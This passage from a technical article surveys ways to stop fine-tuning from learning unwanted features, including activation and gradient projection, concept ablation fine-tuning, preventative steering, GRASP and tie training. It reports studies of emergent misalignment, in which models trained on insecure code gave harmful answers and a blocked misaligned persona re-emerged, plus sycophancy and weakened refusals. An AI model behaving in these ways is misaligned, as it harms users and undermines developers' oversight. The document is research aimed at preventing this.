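A developer can also leave the representation as it is and try to stop fine-tuning from making more use of the unwanted feature. Unlike erasure, this preserves what the model has already learned about the feature. But using the feature still helps fit the training data, so gradient descent continues to change whatever isn't blocked in ways that improve the fit.

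### Activations, gradients and sensitivity

Suppose one layer of a network passes the vector h to the later layers, and the unit vector p is the unwanted direction.

*Activation projection* removes the component of h along p in every forward pass during training, so later layers receive nothing along p. The gradient flowing back through the projection also loses its component along p, so earlier layers get no signal to change their output along p.

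*Gradient projection* does not change the forward pass. If the developer projects only the gradient with respect to h, earlier layers stop learning to write along p, but later layers can still learn to read more from it. Projecting the weight gradients can block both kinds of learning.

A *sensitivity penalty* adds a term to the loss instead. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, in *From Hope to Safety* (2024), used

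(p · ∇f)²

where ∇f is the gradient of the model's output with respect to h. The term is zero when a small change along p leaves the output unchanged. They froze every layer up to the one that produces h, because further training of those layers could change which direction carries the feature. One of their image classifiers had learned that people wearing collars are rarely blond. The penalty can apply to a single class, so the collar can still inform predictions about other classes.

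In the worked example, let fine-tuning start with a weight of 0.4 on length and continue on labels with the weights (1, 0.5, 1). The treatments lead to different scores:

| Treatment of length | Length | F2 | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Activation projection, kept after training | 0 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Activation projection, switched off after training | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Gradient projection | 0.4 | 0.86 | 1 |
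| Very strong sensitivity penalty | 0 | 1.1 | 1 |

Gradient projection freezes the weight on length at 0.4, and formatting (F2) absorbs part of the missing 0.6. With activation projection, formatting absorbs part of length's whole effect. If the developer then switches off the activation projection, the old weight on length takes effect again, and the extra weight on formatting remains.

### One projected step and the steps after it

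Let g be the gradient of the loss, η the step size and p now a unit direction in the space of parameters. An ordinary step moves the parameters by −ηg. Its movement along another unit direction q is −η(q · g). After projection, the movement is

−η [q · g − (p · q)(p · g)]

The projection therefore changes the movement along q by η(p · q)(p · g), where η is the step size, p · q is the overlap and p · g is the removed gradient component. With p = (1, 0), q = (0.6, 0.8), g = (−1, −0.5) and η = 0.1, the movement along q falls from 0.1 to 0.04. With q = (−0.6, 0.8) instead, the movement reverses direction, from −0.02 to 0.04.

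A simple direction in a weight matrix pairs an input vector v with an output vector u. The overlap of two such directions is the overlap of their u vectors times the overlap of their v vectors. If each is 0.6, the combined overlap is 0.36, so blocking one direction in the weights can disturb related features less than removing a direction from the activations.

If p and q are at right angles, the first projected step moves the model along q by the same amount as an unprojected step, but later steps can differ. In the worked example, length and formatting have separate weights, but blocking length still results in a higher weight on formatting, because the part of the labels that length would have explained remains in the residual.

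Projected training stops when the only gradient left points along p. At that point the remaining parameters fit the data as well as they can without p, but the loss is still higher than it would be without the block. A linear model with a fixed list of features can't reduce the loss any further. A deep network may be able to compute the blocked feature in another way, and the remaining loss then pushes it to do so.

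### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned language models to write code with hidden security flaws, and the models began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Every training example contained both the coding task and a sign of bad intent, so neither appeared in the data without the other.

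In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025), Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which applies activation projection throughout fine-tuning. To find directions, they either ran a principal component analysis (PCA) on the differences between activations before and after ordinary fine-tuning, or used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many features. They looked at the text that activated each direction most and chose the directions that seemed undesirable, such as those for crime, violence or secrets. They did not need examples of misaligned answers or data from the test questions.

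When models were fine-tuned on insecure code, the PCA version of CAFT reduced misaligned answers by a factor of 18 in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and by a factor of 6 in a Mistral model with 24 billion. The models still learned to write insecure code. Training on fewer examples gave more misalignment for the same coding score, so CAFT did more than limit how much the models learned. Blocking random directions reduced misalignment less than blocking the chosen ones.

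The researchers also tested CAFT on multiple-choice tasks in which a misleading cue agreed with the right answer in all the training data. In one, the model had to choose a pronoun by grammar rather than by the stereotype of a profession. On test data with the cue reversed, CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. It failed where the wanted and unwanted features were closely related, as when the model had to attend to a question about subject–verb agreement and ignore one about pronouns.

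*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) notes that CAFT's results on emergent misalignment cover only two models. Choosing directions by hand also takes a lot of work. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) replaces part of the human judgement with a causal test. It keeps a feature only if adding it to the original model causes misalignment and subtracting it from the misaligned model reduces misalignment. This excludes features that change along with misalignment but don't cause it.

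In a later online discussion, Casademunt separated the two effects of activation projection. One variant removed the component from the activations but let the full gradient through. It worked almost as well as CAFT in one of the two models and not at all in the other. A second variant, which removed the component only from the gradient, recovered most of CAFT's effect in the model where the first variant failed, but didn't work in the other model.

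A possible reason is that setting activations to zero along a misaligned direction pushes the model towards misalignment if the original model's activations are usually negative along that direction. Fine-tuning then puts less pressure on the model to learn the trait from the data. Casademunt tested this by adding a constant vector during training in place of the projection. In the model where changing the activations had been enough, the vector that worked had the same sign as the shift caused by the projection, and in the other model it had the opposite sign. Both vectors had to be about three to five times as large as the average projection to recover nearly the full effect.

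This doesn't explain why removing only the gradient failed in one model. Casademunt suggests that later layers may have learned to read more from the blocked directions, which would mean the block was incomplete, or that the model may have used other misaligned directions instead.

Other results on gradient projection are also mixed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that projecting a persona direction out of the activations reduced misalignment, but projecting it out of the weight gradient had no effect. It also summarises experiments by Drake and Eberstadt, in which activation projection lowered misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6% during low-rank fine-tuning, while removing a random direction left it at 4.4%. When they fine-tuned all the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model, activation projection lowered misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%.

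### Supplying the trait during training

*Preventative steering* adds the unwanted direction to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Suppose a trait is at level 1 in the training data and level 0 in the initial model. If the added vector supplies a level of c, the weights need to learn only 1 − c, which is the level left after the vector is removed. The model therefore learns none of the trait when c = 1, and more than the data contain when c is negative. The negative case fits another result of Drake and Eberstadt, who found that steering away from the persona during training raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%.

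In the worked example, the equivalent is to add 0.6·F1 to the score during training. Together with the existing weight of 0.4, this supplies the full effect of length, so the weight on formatting doesn't change to compensate. After the developer removes the added term, the coefficients are (0.4, 0.5, 1), with formatting still at 0.5, unlike in the methods in the table above.

The analogy is limited because a steering vector is usually the same for every input, so it can supply a trait's average level but not its variation between answers. That may be enough for bad intent that runs through a whole dataset, but it would not be enough for length, which differs from one answer to the next.

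Steering can also weaken the intended effects of training. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93% but also made the model hallucinate more. Preventative steering returned hallucination to its original level but lowered accuracy to 79%. Subtracting the vector after training, instead of steering during it, lowered accuracy to 37%. Chen and Arditi suggest that new facts and invented ones are alike for the model, since it would have assigned both a low probability before fine-tuning.

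They also applied the method to medical data that didn't encourage any bad trait. Sycophancy and hallucination scores fell from their ordinary levels to about zero, as the simple model predicts when c is larger than the level in the data. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed.

MMLU does not measure related traits such as willingness to refuse harmful requests. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) measured refusal in three models in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. Steering against hallucination at the highest strength reduced the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench, a safety test, from 61.0% to 22.0% in a Llama model, from 72.3% to 4.4% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 91.2% to 6.3% in a larger one. Hallucination, the target trait, changed much less than refusal and stayed at 70% or above.

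In this case the side effect was welcome, but the steering vector may not have acted on refusal directly. Without steering, fine-tuning on the hallucination data had left the models much more willing to comply with unsafe requests than fine-tuning on the sycophancy data (61% against 8% for Llama). Steering may only have reduced that damage. When Tang and colleagues steered against sycophancy, the changes were mostly smaller and the safety tests gave conflicting results. In the larger Qwen model, compliance was unchanged on HarmBench but rose from 42% to 59% on another test of unsafe requests. Each setting was run only once, so some of these differences may be chance.

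### Blocking the main direction of a first run

CAFT and preventative steering require the developer to know which trait to look for. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, GRASP, for finding the direction without labels. GRASP builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a network's weight matrices and trains a small correction ΔW to each.

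GRASP has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. For each correction ΔW, find its largest singular value and the corresponding unit vectors u and v. The matrix uvᵀ is the single read-and-write direction that accounts for most of ΔW.
3. Discard the corrections and fine-tune again from the original model, removing the component along uvᵀ from each weight gradient.

For a gradient matrix g, the projection is

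g − (uᵀ g v) uvᵀ

This method aims to keep uᵀWv, the weight matrix's component along uvᵀ, at its original value. The model can still use what it learned about the trait before fine-tuning. Activation projection would also block the model from using that earlier learning, which could hurt task performance if the original model relied on it.

The method works only if the largest direction carries the unwanted trait rather than the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues split each example's gradient into an unwanted part and a task part, and make three assumptions:

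- The unwanted part has the same direction in every example and differs only in size.
- The average task gradient is spread about evenly over many directions, and the rest of the task gradient is independent noise.
- The average unwanted part is much larger than the average task gradient and the noise that remains after averaging.

Let a be the average size of the unwanted part, M the size of the average task gradient and r the number of directions over which the task is spread. Their first theorem gives a lower bound on the overlap between the direction GRASP finds and the true unwanted one:

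overlap ≥ 1 − 2M / (a√r) − noise

where the noise term shrinks as the number of examples grows. The proof compares two values of uᵀΔWv, with ΔW scaled to the average gradient. Ignoring noise, the true unwanted direction gives at least a − M/√r. The direction GRASP finds gives at most a times the overlap, plus M/√r. By definition it gives the largest value of any direction, so the second expression can't be smaller than the first. Rearranging gives the bound.

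If the unwanted part is five times the size of the task gradient and the task is spread over 25 directions, the overlap is at least 0.92. If the size ratio stays the same but the task has only one direction, the bound falls to 0.6. If the two parts are equally large and the task has four directions, the bound is zero, so the theorem doesn't constrain what GRASP has found.

The second theorem states that the projection removes almost all of the unwanted part of any later gradient and at most about 1/√r of the average task gradient, where r is the number of directions blocked. That limit is 20% with 25 directions and 100% with one.

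GRASP can therefore fail when the task's gradient is concentrated in one direction. Suppose the average gradient has an unwanted component of size 2 and a task component of size 3 at right angles to it. The largest singular value then belongs to the task, so GRASP blocks the task's direction and the model still learns the trait. If the task and trait share a direction, no choice of direction can separate them, much as LEACE can't keep a task whose label is identical to the erased one.

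Gilligan-Lee and colleagues see it as a strength that the bound guarantees nothing when the assumptions fail, because the theorem then doesn't identify a trait that isn't dominant. But the algorithm still returns a direction and blocks it, so, as the researchers recommend, a developer has to check what that direction does.

They support the third assumption with a result from Betley and colleagues. Models trained on the same insecure code did not become misaligned when someone in the training examples had asked for it for teaching. The original model presumably assigns a lower probability to a malicious author than to a helpful teacher, so learning to imitate the malicious author requires a larger change. The assumption is therefore plausible for that dataset, but less plausible for length in a reward model, where annotators may reward length and quality to a similar degree.

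### Results on code, medical advice and politics

The main test fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code. The task score is the share of code completions with security flaws, which was 39.9% before fine-tuning. Misalignment is the share of harmful answers among 800 responses to general questions, before and after the exclusion of incoherent ones:

| Method | Misaligned, all responses | Misaligned, incoherent excluded | Task score |
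|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.1% | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with PCA | – | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with autoencoder | – | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Labelled probe, 1 epoch | 1.0% | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Labelled probe, 2 epochs | 9.8% | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

After three epochs (passes through the training data), GRASP had removed all measured misalignment and kept 97% of the gain in task score.

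The fall from 59.1% to 0.0% overstates the change in harmful intent. Ordinary fine-tuning gave only 4.0% when incoherent responses didn't count, so most of the answers behind the 59.1% were probably incoherent. Some may have been code in reply to ordinary questions, because the judge did not filter code out. Zero cases in 800 responses is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, close to CAFT's 0.5%. GRASP's clearer advantage over CAFT is its higher task score.

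For the medical test, the researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on subtly wrong medical advice. GRASP lowered misalignment on general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%, or from about 21 responses to about 4. A version of CAFT that used directions from the same first run lowered it to 1.3%. The task score here measured how closely medical answers followed the style of the training data, from 0 to 5. It was 2.28 with or without GRASP and 2.85 with CAFT, so neither method was better on both measures. Removing the direction only after training gave the lowest misalignment, 0.3%, but the task score fell to 1.18 and the model refused 65 of the 800 general questions.

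The political test used 3,407 documents of financial advice from Reddit, of which 70% leaned right and the rest were neutral. After ordinary fine-tuning, the rightward score on unrelated political topics rose from 0.336 to 0.473. With GRASP it rose to 0.397, less than half as much. A judge also scored the financial content of the answers from 0 to 5, and GRASP raised this score from 0.77 to 0.99.

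But the original model had scored 1.69, so fine-tuning had made the financial answers worse, and GRASP prevented part of that loss too. GRASP may have just kept the model closer to where it started. The medical result is evidence against this as a general explanation, since the model learned the training style as well with GRASP as without it. A comparison with shorter training, like the one Casademunt and colleagues made for CAFT, would show whether this explains the result on the political data.

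### The return of a blocked trait

The labelled probe in the table used the same kind of gradient projection as GRASP, but took its direction from the difference in average activations between misaligned and aligned answers. After one epoch, 1.0% of responses were misaligned, rising to 9.8% after two. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues explain that the model learned to encode the persona in new directions.

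The remaining loss could produce this result, which conflicts with the paper's first assumption. The second theorem covers any later gradient only because that assumption keeps the unwanted part in one direction throughout training. If the trait can move to another direction, blocking nearly all of it in each gradient does not ensure that the finished model lacks it.

The result also has simpler explanations. The labelled direction may have overlapped only partly with the direction in which the trait enters the weights. An overlap of 0.6 would leave a component 0.8 times as large as the original, and ordinary training along that component could bring the trait back without any new encoding. The model had also learned less overall after one epoch. Its task score had risen by 72% of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning by then, and by 99% after two epochs. More training can't be the whole explanation,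 because GRASP kept misalignment at zero for three epochs and reached almost the same task score.

To distinguish these explanations, researchers could measure how much the weight change during the second epoch overlaps with the main direction of the ordinary run. A large overlap would mean that the probe had missed part of the original direction. If the overlap was small, they could look for a new direction in that change and apply the test from *BLOCK-EM*. If re-encoding had occurred, adding the new direction to the original model should cause misalignment, and subtracting it from the relapsed model should reduce misalignment. They would also need several random seeds and a longer run of GRASP, because three epochs may be too few for a slower substitute to appear.

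### Projected gradients and actual updates

Projecting a direction out of a weight matrix's gradient stops plain gradient descent from moving the weights along that direction. Most language models are trained with AdamW, which scales each parameter's step separately, and this scaling can restore movement along the blocked direction.

Suppose the blocked direction is (1, 1)/√2 and the gradient is (3, 1). Removing the gradient's component along that direction leaves (1, −1). If AdamW then scales the first parameter's step by 1 and the second's by 0.5, the result is (1, −0.5), which has a component of about 0.35 along the blocked direction. *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) derives a bound on this leakage that depends on how unequal the scaling factors are. If they are all equal, there is no leakage. In this example, the leakage equals the bound.

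LoRA adds another source. It writes ΔW as a product BA of two thin matrices, and a small step of plain gradient descent on B and A changes the product by approximately

−η (g AᵀA + B Bᵀ g)

Even if g has no component along uvᵀ, this change can have one.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues measured the total leakage in their medical model. Across 196 weight matrices, the component of ΔW along uvᵀ averaged 0.718 of ΔW's size after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.015 with GRASP, where the largest value was 0.061. This is a reduction by a factor of about 49, so the projection worked almost as intended in that model. Some leakage probably remained, because a random direction in a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix would typically give about 0.001. The measurement covers one small model trained for one epoch and can't detect a trait that has moved to another direction. Nobody has reported the same measurement for the 32-billion-parameter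 run in which misalignment returned.

Projecting AdamW's finished update avoids leakage in that step, but it can produce misleading results. Xu (2026), in *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories*, trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, where accuracy on new problems rises suddenly long after the model has fitted its training data. Removing three selected directions from AdamW's updates seemed to bring this rise forward by a factor of 1.21, from step 3,342 to step 2,758 on average. Removing the directions from the gradient before AdamW processed it brought the rise forward only slightly, from step 3,358 to step 3,300. Xu attributes the difference to AdamW's running averages, which still contain information from the full gradient when only the update is projected.

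The order made a much larger difference in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned a Mistral model on a new task while trying to preserve its correct answers to old questions. Whenever a step would have raised the loss on those questions, they used a projection to remove the component responsible. With a single constraint for all the old questions, projecting the gradient before Adam preserved 97.83% of the old answers. Projecting the finished update preserved 7.07%, hardly more than the 5.43% without any protection. The main set had only 23 questions, but the difference was also large on two other sets of 60 (54.58% against 3.65%).

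Every projected update had met the constraint, but the constraint covers only the slope of the old loss at one point. If the old loss is (x² + y²)/2 and the model is at (1, 0), a step of (0, 0.5) is perpendicular to the gradient but still raises the loss from 0.5 to 0.625. A second identical step, taken without recomputing the gradient, raises it to 1.

This curvature does not affect GRASP in the same way, because uᵀWv is linear in the weights and a truly projected update leaves it exactly unchanged. But GRASP also fixes u and v before the second run. As training changes the other weights, the same value of uᵀWv can come to affect the model's answers differently.

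## Changing the training data so that the features come apart

When developers refit a reward model without length, the weight on formatting includes part of length's effect, because the labels depend on length and formatting predicts length. New training data can remove the correlation between formatting and length. Suppose a writer produces a new version of every answer in the worked example, at a random length but with the same formatting and quality, and annotators compare the new versions. Formatting (F2) no longer predicts length, so a reward model refitted without length gives F2 a weight of 0.5, which reflects only its own effect, instead of 1.1.

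This works only if the writer can change length alone and the labels fit the new pairs. If the developer reuses the old labels to save money, the weight on F2 returns to 1.1, because annotators gave those labels to the old answers, in which formatting and length were correlated.

New annotation is expensive, so most methods assume a label instead. They assume either that the version of an answer with more of the unwanted feature is worse or that both versions are equally good.

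### Counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made the first assumption. They studied five features that reward models may overvalue: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (touching on many points without saying much about any). To measure each one, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions so that both carried traces of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

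*Skew* is how often a model prefers the version with more of the feature, and *miscalibration* is how often it disagrees with most of the human judges. Four reward models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs on average.

For the correction, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They kept the original label and fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, in some cases with extra ordinary pairs. Average miscalibration fell to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The changes for each feature, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals, were:

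| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Only vagueness and jargon clearly improved on both measures. The assumed label for structure is doubtful, because people preferred the structured version about as often as the models did, roughly nine times out of ten. Adding a list to a rejected answer may well have improved it. Bharadwaj and colleagues think miscalibration rose for structure and sycophancy because the models were overcorrected, having not favoured these features too much to begin with.

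Overcorrection is a general risk with one-sided labels. If two answers differ only in jargon and the plainer one is always preferred, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the penalty on jargon grows, so only the rest of the training data limits the penalty. The pairs in this experiment were less extreme, because the rejected answer was already worse before GPT-4o added anything. A model that ignores jargon would rank many of these pairs correctly and learn little from them.

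Bharadwaj and colleagues do not report how a model trained against one feature scored on the other four, so it is unclear whether correcting one bias changed another. They also trained on length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs each. Skew fell from 60.1% to 45.2% for length, from 47.5% to about 23% for jargon and from about 61% to 38.5% for vagueness, so training can reduce all three at once. They do not report results for structure or sycophancy, the two features left out of this training, where a side effect would be easiest to see.

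### Training on ties

The second assumption leads to *tie training*, which *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes for both DPO and reward models. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in unwanted features. The developer picks the winner at random and adds the pair to the ordinary training data, without changing the loss function.

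If the model scores one answer m points above the other, the average loss over the two possible labels is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)], where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

This is smallest at m = 0. Unlike a one-sided pair, a tie therefore stops pushing once the model is indifferent.

Their analysis starts with ordinary preference pairs. It assumes that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in a fixed list of features, up to normalisation, and that differences in score are small. The weights w that DPO learns, relative to the reference policy, then satisfy

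Σ w = (2/β) μ

where μ is the average difference in features between preferred and rejected answers, and Σ is the second-moment matrix of those differences. The first theorem states that unwanted features "generically" get non-zero weight if preferred answers have more or less of them on average, or if they are correlated with the wanted features.

The theorem holds only generically, and one exception matters here. Suppose length and quality correlate at 0.3, annotators judge only quality and follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the model being trained can represent quality exactly. Preferred answers are longer on average, so both of the theorem's conditions hold, but the two contributions to length's weight cancel, leaving it at zero. So correlation with quality isn't enough to make a model rely on length. There must also be another flaw, such as annotators who reward length or a model that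 represents quality imperfectly.

A non-zero weight does no harm while the correlations stay the same. If they change when people use the model, and the wanted features keep the same averages, the average log-probability of the correct preference changes by about

(β/2) · (weight on the unwanted feature) · (change in its average difference)

Suppose β times the weight on length is 0.4, and better answers are half a standard deviation longer in training but half a standard deviation shorter in use. The average log-probability then falls by about 0.2. More data from the same source would not help, because the weight on length comes from the training distribution, not from sampling error. The same argument applies to reward models, whose usual loss is the DPO loss with β set to 1 and no reference policy.

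### Which features the ties should vary

If only length varies in the ties, formatting absorbs length's effect again, because the two features are still correlated in the ordinary pairs. The table applies the small-margin formula to the worked example and gives the coefficients of length and F2. Any feature that varies in the ties varies as much there as in the ordinary pairs, and the weight of quality is 1 throughout.

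| Share of ties | Only length varies | Both vary independently | Both vary, correlated at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 |
| 30% | 0.60, 0.74 | 0.71, 0.47 | 0.70, 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.39, 0.87 | 0.53, 0.39 | 0.50, 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.07, 1.06 | 0.12, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.05 |

When the ties vary only length, F2's weight approaches 1.1, the same as when the developer withholds length. Ties that vary both features reduce both weights. If the features are as correlated in the ties as in the ordinary pairs, the weights shrink in proportion and neither feature replaces the other. A developer who considers formatting harmless and wants to keep its weight at 0.5 would need new labels, because none of these designs keeps it there.

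The main theorem on tie training concerns the combined contribution of all unwanted features to the variance of the score, not each weight separately, so it is compatible with the first column. In the worked example, that contribution falls from 1.85 to 1.21 as length-only ties come to dominate, although the weight on F2 more than doubles. An explicit formula for the reduction assumes that the unwanted features are uncorrelated with each other, which rules out absorption between them.

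Ties change how the equations for wanted and unwanted features interact. The theorem also needs the *stability assumption* that this change doesn't strengthen the overall push towards unwanted features. The assumption always holds with a single unwanted feature but can fail with two.

Suppose annotators reward feature A with a weight of 1 and penalise feature B with a weight of −1, and that A and B each correlate with quality at 0.6 but not with each other. As tied pairs that differ only in A come to dominate the training data, A's weight goes to zero and B's goes to −1.56. The ties make the problem worse, because the variance due to unwanted features rises from 2 to 2.44.

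Ties can also change the weights on wanted features. In a simulation with linear models, Moya and colleagues found that ties moved these weights most of the way to the values they would have after training if the unwanted features were absent, an effect they call decontamination. Those values are right if annotators ignore the unwanted features, as the paper assumes. But if annotators reward length for its own sake and longer answers tend to be better, the weight on quality ends up too high, as it does when the developer withholds length.

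### Experiments with ties

Small neural networks trained on artificial data were about 25% accurate when the researchers reversed the correlation between unwanted features and quality. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs did not change this, but making ties a quarter of the data raised accuracy to about 70%.

They also fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to choose between two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined the right choice, while seven other attributes, such as the age of the building and the size of the lobby, merely went along with it in training. The table gives accuracy when that correlation was unchanged, absent or reversed:

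| Training data | Unchanged | Absent | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Plus ties with little contrast | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| Plus ties with large contrast | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both kinds of tie added the same amount of data, so the additional gain under reversal came from the contrast. Oddly, though, accuracy with high-contrast ties was lower with no correlation than with a reversed one. This may be because these ties always gave one hotel the best value on all seven attributes and the other the worst, which constrained only the attributes' combined effect. Positive and negative weights could then have remained, cancelling out when all seven attributes moved together but not when they varied separately. Measuring the model's reliance on each attribute would test this.

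Ties also differ in how much they help. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) calculated the effect of adding one tie, including how training on the ordinary pairs readjusts the other weights. This readjustment causes some ties to increase the reliance on unwanted features. In linear simulations, the calculation correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 99.8% of ties, including every tie predicted to do harm.

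The full calculation takes a lot of computation, so they also tried choosing the ties on which an already trained model shows the strongest preference. Accuracy on reversed hotel data was 92.1% with 500 ties chosen this way and 74.6% with 500 random ties. In a second task, where the better answer usually had more emojis in training, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

All these experiments used artificial features that the researchers could vary at will. The experiments also measured choices between given answers, not the text that a trained policy writes, so they can't rule out the kind of drift that appeared in the GRPO experiment.

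On real data, someone has to judge which answers are equally good. In a discussion of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a commenter considered a careful but imperfect judge. Ties chosen by this judge would teach the model to ignore whatever fools only a hasty judge. The reply conceded that these ties could not take the model beyond the careful judge's own standard. If the careful judge favours confident answers, they may rate a confident answer as equal to a better, less confident one.

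### Pairs built from a causal graph

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) create pairs of answers labeled as ties without specifying which features are unwanted. They assume a causal graph in which the preference depends on how well an answer responds to its prompt, while "artifacts" such as length depend only on the answer and don't affect the preference. Two answers written for other prompts are then equally irrelevant to the current prompt, so the pair is a tie even if the answers differ in length or format.

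Such answers differ in many ways at once, and their length and formatting remain correlated. This resembles the last column of the table of tie designs, where no unwanted feature replaces another. The weak point is the graph, because some good qualities, such as clear writing, don't depend on the prompt either. A model trained on these ties would learn to give clear writing less weight.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava et al., 2026) uses a different graph, in which only the attributes that a language model lists as ones that ought to determine quality have an arrow to the preference. The method then produces pairs that differ in one listed attribute, with the better version as the winner, and pairs that differ in other respects, labeled as ties. The first kind of pair trains the reward model to keep the wanted features, and the ties train it to suppress the rest. The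 guarantee depends on the list being complete, since the ties would also train the model to suppress any good attribute the list omits.

### Reweighting existing pairs

A developer can also change a correlation by reweighting existing answers instead of writing new ones. In the lopsided set described at the start, 80% of answers are either long with lists or short without them. Giving these a weight of 0.625 and the rest a weight of 2.5 gives all four combinations of length and lists the same total weight, which lowers the correlation between the two features from 0.6 to zero. Each answer keeps its original score, so the developer doesn't have to assume any labels.

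Weighting makes the estimate noisier, as if the original set had only 64% as many answers. If the correlation had been 0.95, that figure would be about 10%. With a perfect correlation, no weights would work, because the set would contain no long answers without lists or short ones with them.

*Patterning in Practice*, by Wang, Donoway and Murfet, chooses its weights by *susceptibilities*, which measure how much a model's behaviour responds to a small change in the weight of part of the training data. To first order, the effect of many small changes is their sum. In principle, a developer could therefore look for weights that reduce the preference for length and leave the preference for formatting where it is. Writing a and b for the lists of susceptibilities of the two preferences, and δ for the changes in weight, the conditions are

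a · δ = −(desired reduction), b · δ = 0

A solution exists unless a is a multiple of b, that is, unless every example affects the two preferences in the same ratio. If a and b are nearly proportional, the changes in weight must be large, which may make the first-order estimate wrong. The second condition protects only the preferences the developer thought to include.

### Naming the trait in the prompt

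*Inoculation prompting* changes the instructions in the training data but not the answers or labels. The developer adds a request for the unwanted trait to the prompts during fine-tuning and removes the request afterwards. The request elicits the trait during training, as the steering vector does in preventative steering, so the weights learn less of it.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers that were all in both Spanish and capital letters. When the training prompt said that the model always speaks Spanish, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the prompt was removed. Naming one trait therefore did not prevent the model from learning the other. This is useful if the other trait is the purpose of the training, but if both are unwanted, the prompt has to name both.

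Spanish and capitals are easy to separate because the model could already produce either one alone, but length and formatting are harder. Suppose the training answers have one unit more of each than the model's usual answers, and a request for long answers makes the model add one unit of length and 0.6 units of formatting. Training with that request then has to add only the remaining 0.4 units of formatting, so the request reduces how much formatting the model learns as well as how much length. This would happen because of how the model responds to the request, even if the two features were uncorrelated in the training data.

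The training data still show the trait whenever the prompt includes an instruction to show it. A user whose instructions resemble the training prompt might bring the trait back, so a test without such a prompt can't establish that the trait is gone.

### Features that nobody can vary alone

Rewriting a real answer usually changes several features at once. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate length by expanding a ten-word sentence about the benefits of exercise. The longer version adds examples of sports, a recommended duration and a stress hormone, but it also uses more jargon and replaces a flat claim with "may". Their published instruction for removing list structure is identical to the one for removing agreement with the user. This may be a misprint, but if they used it, the pairs meant to isolate structure also differed in something else.

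Even a little extra quality in the longer rewrites can distort the learned weights. Suppose each rewrite adds one standard deviation of length and 0.3 of quality, and the developer labels the pairs as ties. In the worked example, with enough ties, the weights approach −0.23 for length, 1.24 for F2 and 0.76 for quality. The penalty on length cancels the reward for the rewrites' extra quality, and the model gives quality too little weight everywhere else.

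Bullet points and length can vary separately only within limits. A writer can turn a 300-word answer into a list without changing its length much, but can't do the same with a five-word answer. Pairs of list and prose versions can teach a model to separate the two features at lengths where both versions exist, but its scores for very short answers depend on extrapolation.

Hedging and expressed confidence are harder to separate because they are linked by the meaning of the words. Adding "I'm not sure, but" to an answer lowers its expressed confidence, so no pair of answers can differ in hedging and match in confidence. If one feature fully determines the other, a developer can't get separate weights for them by adding or reweighting pairs.

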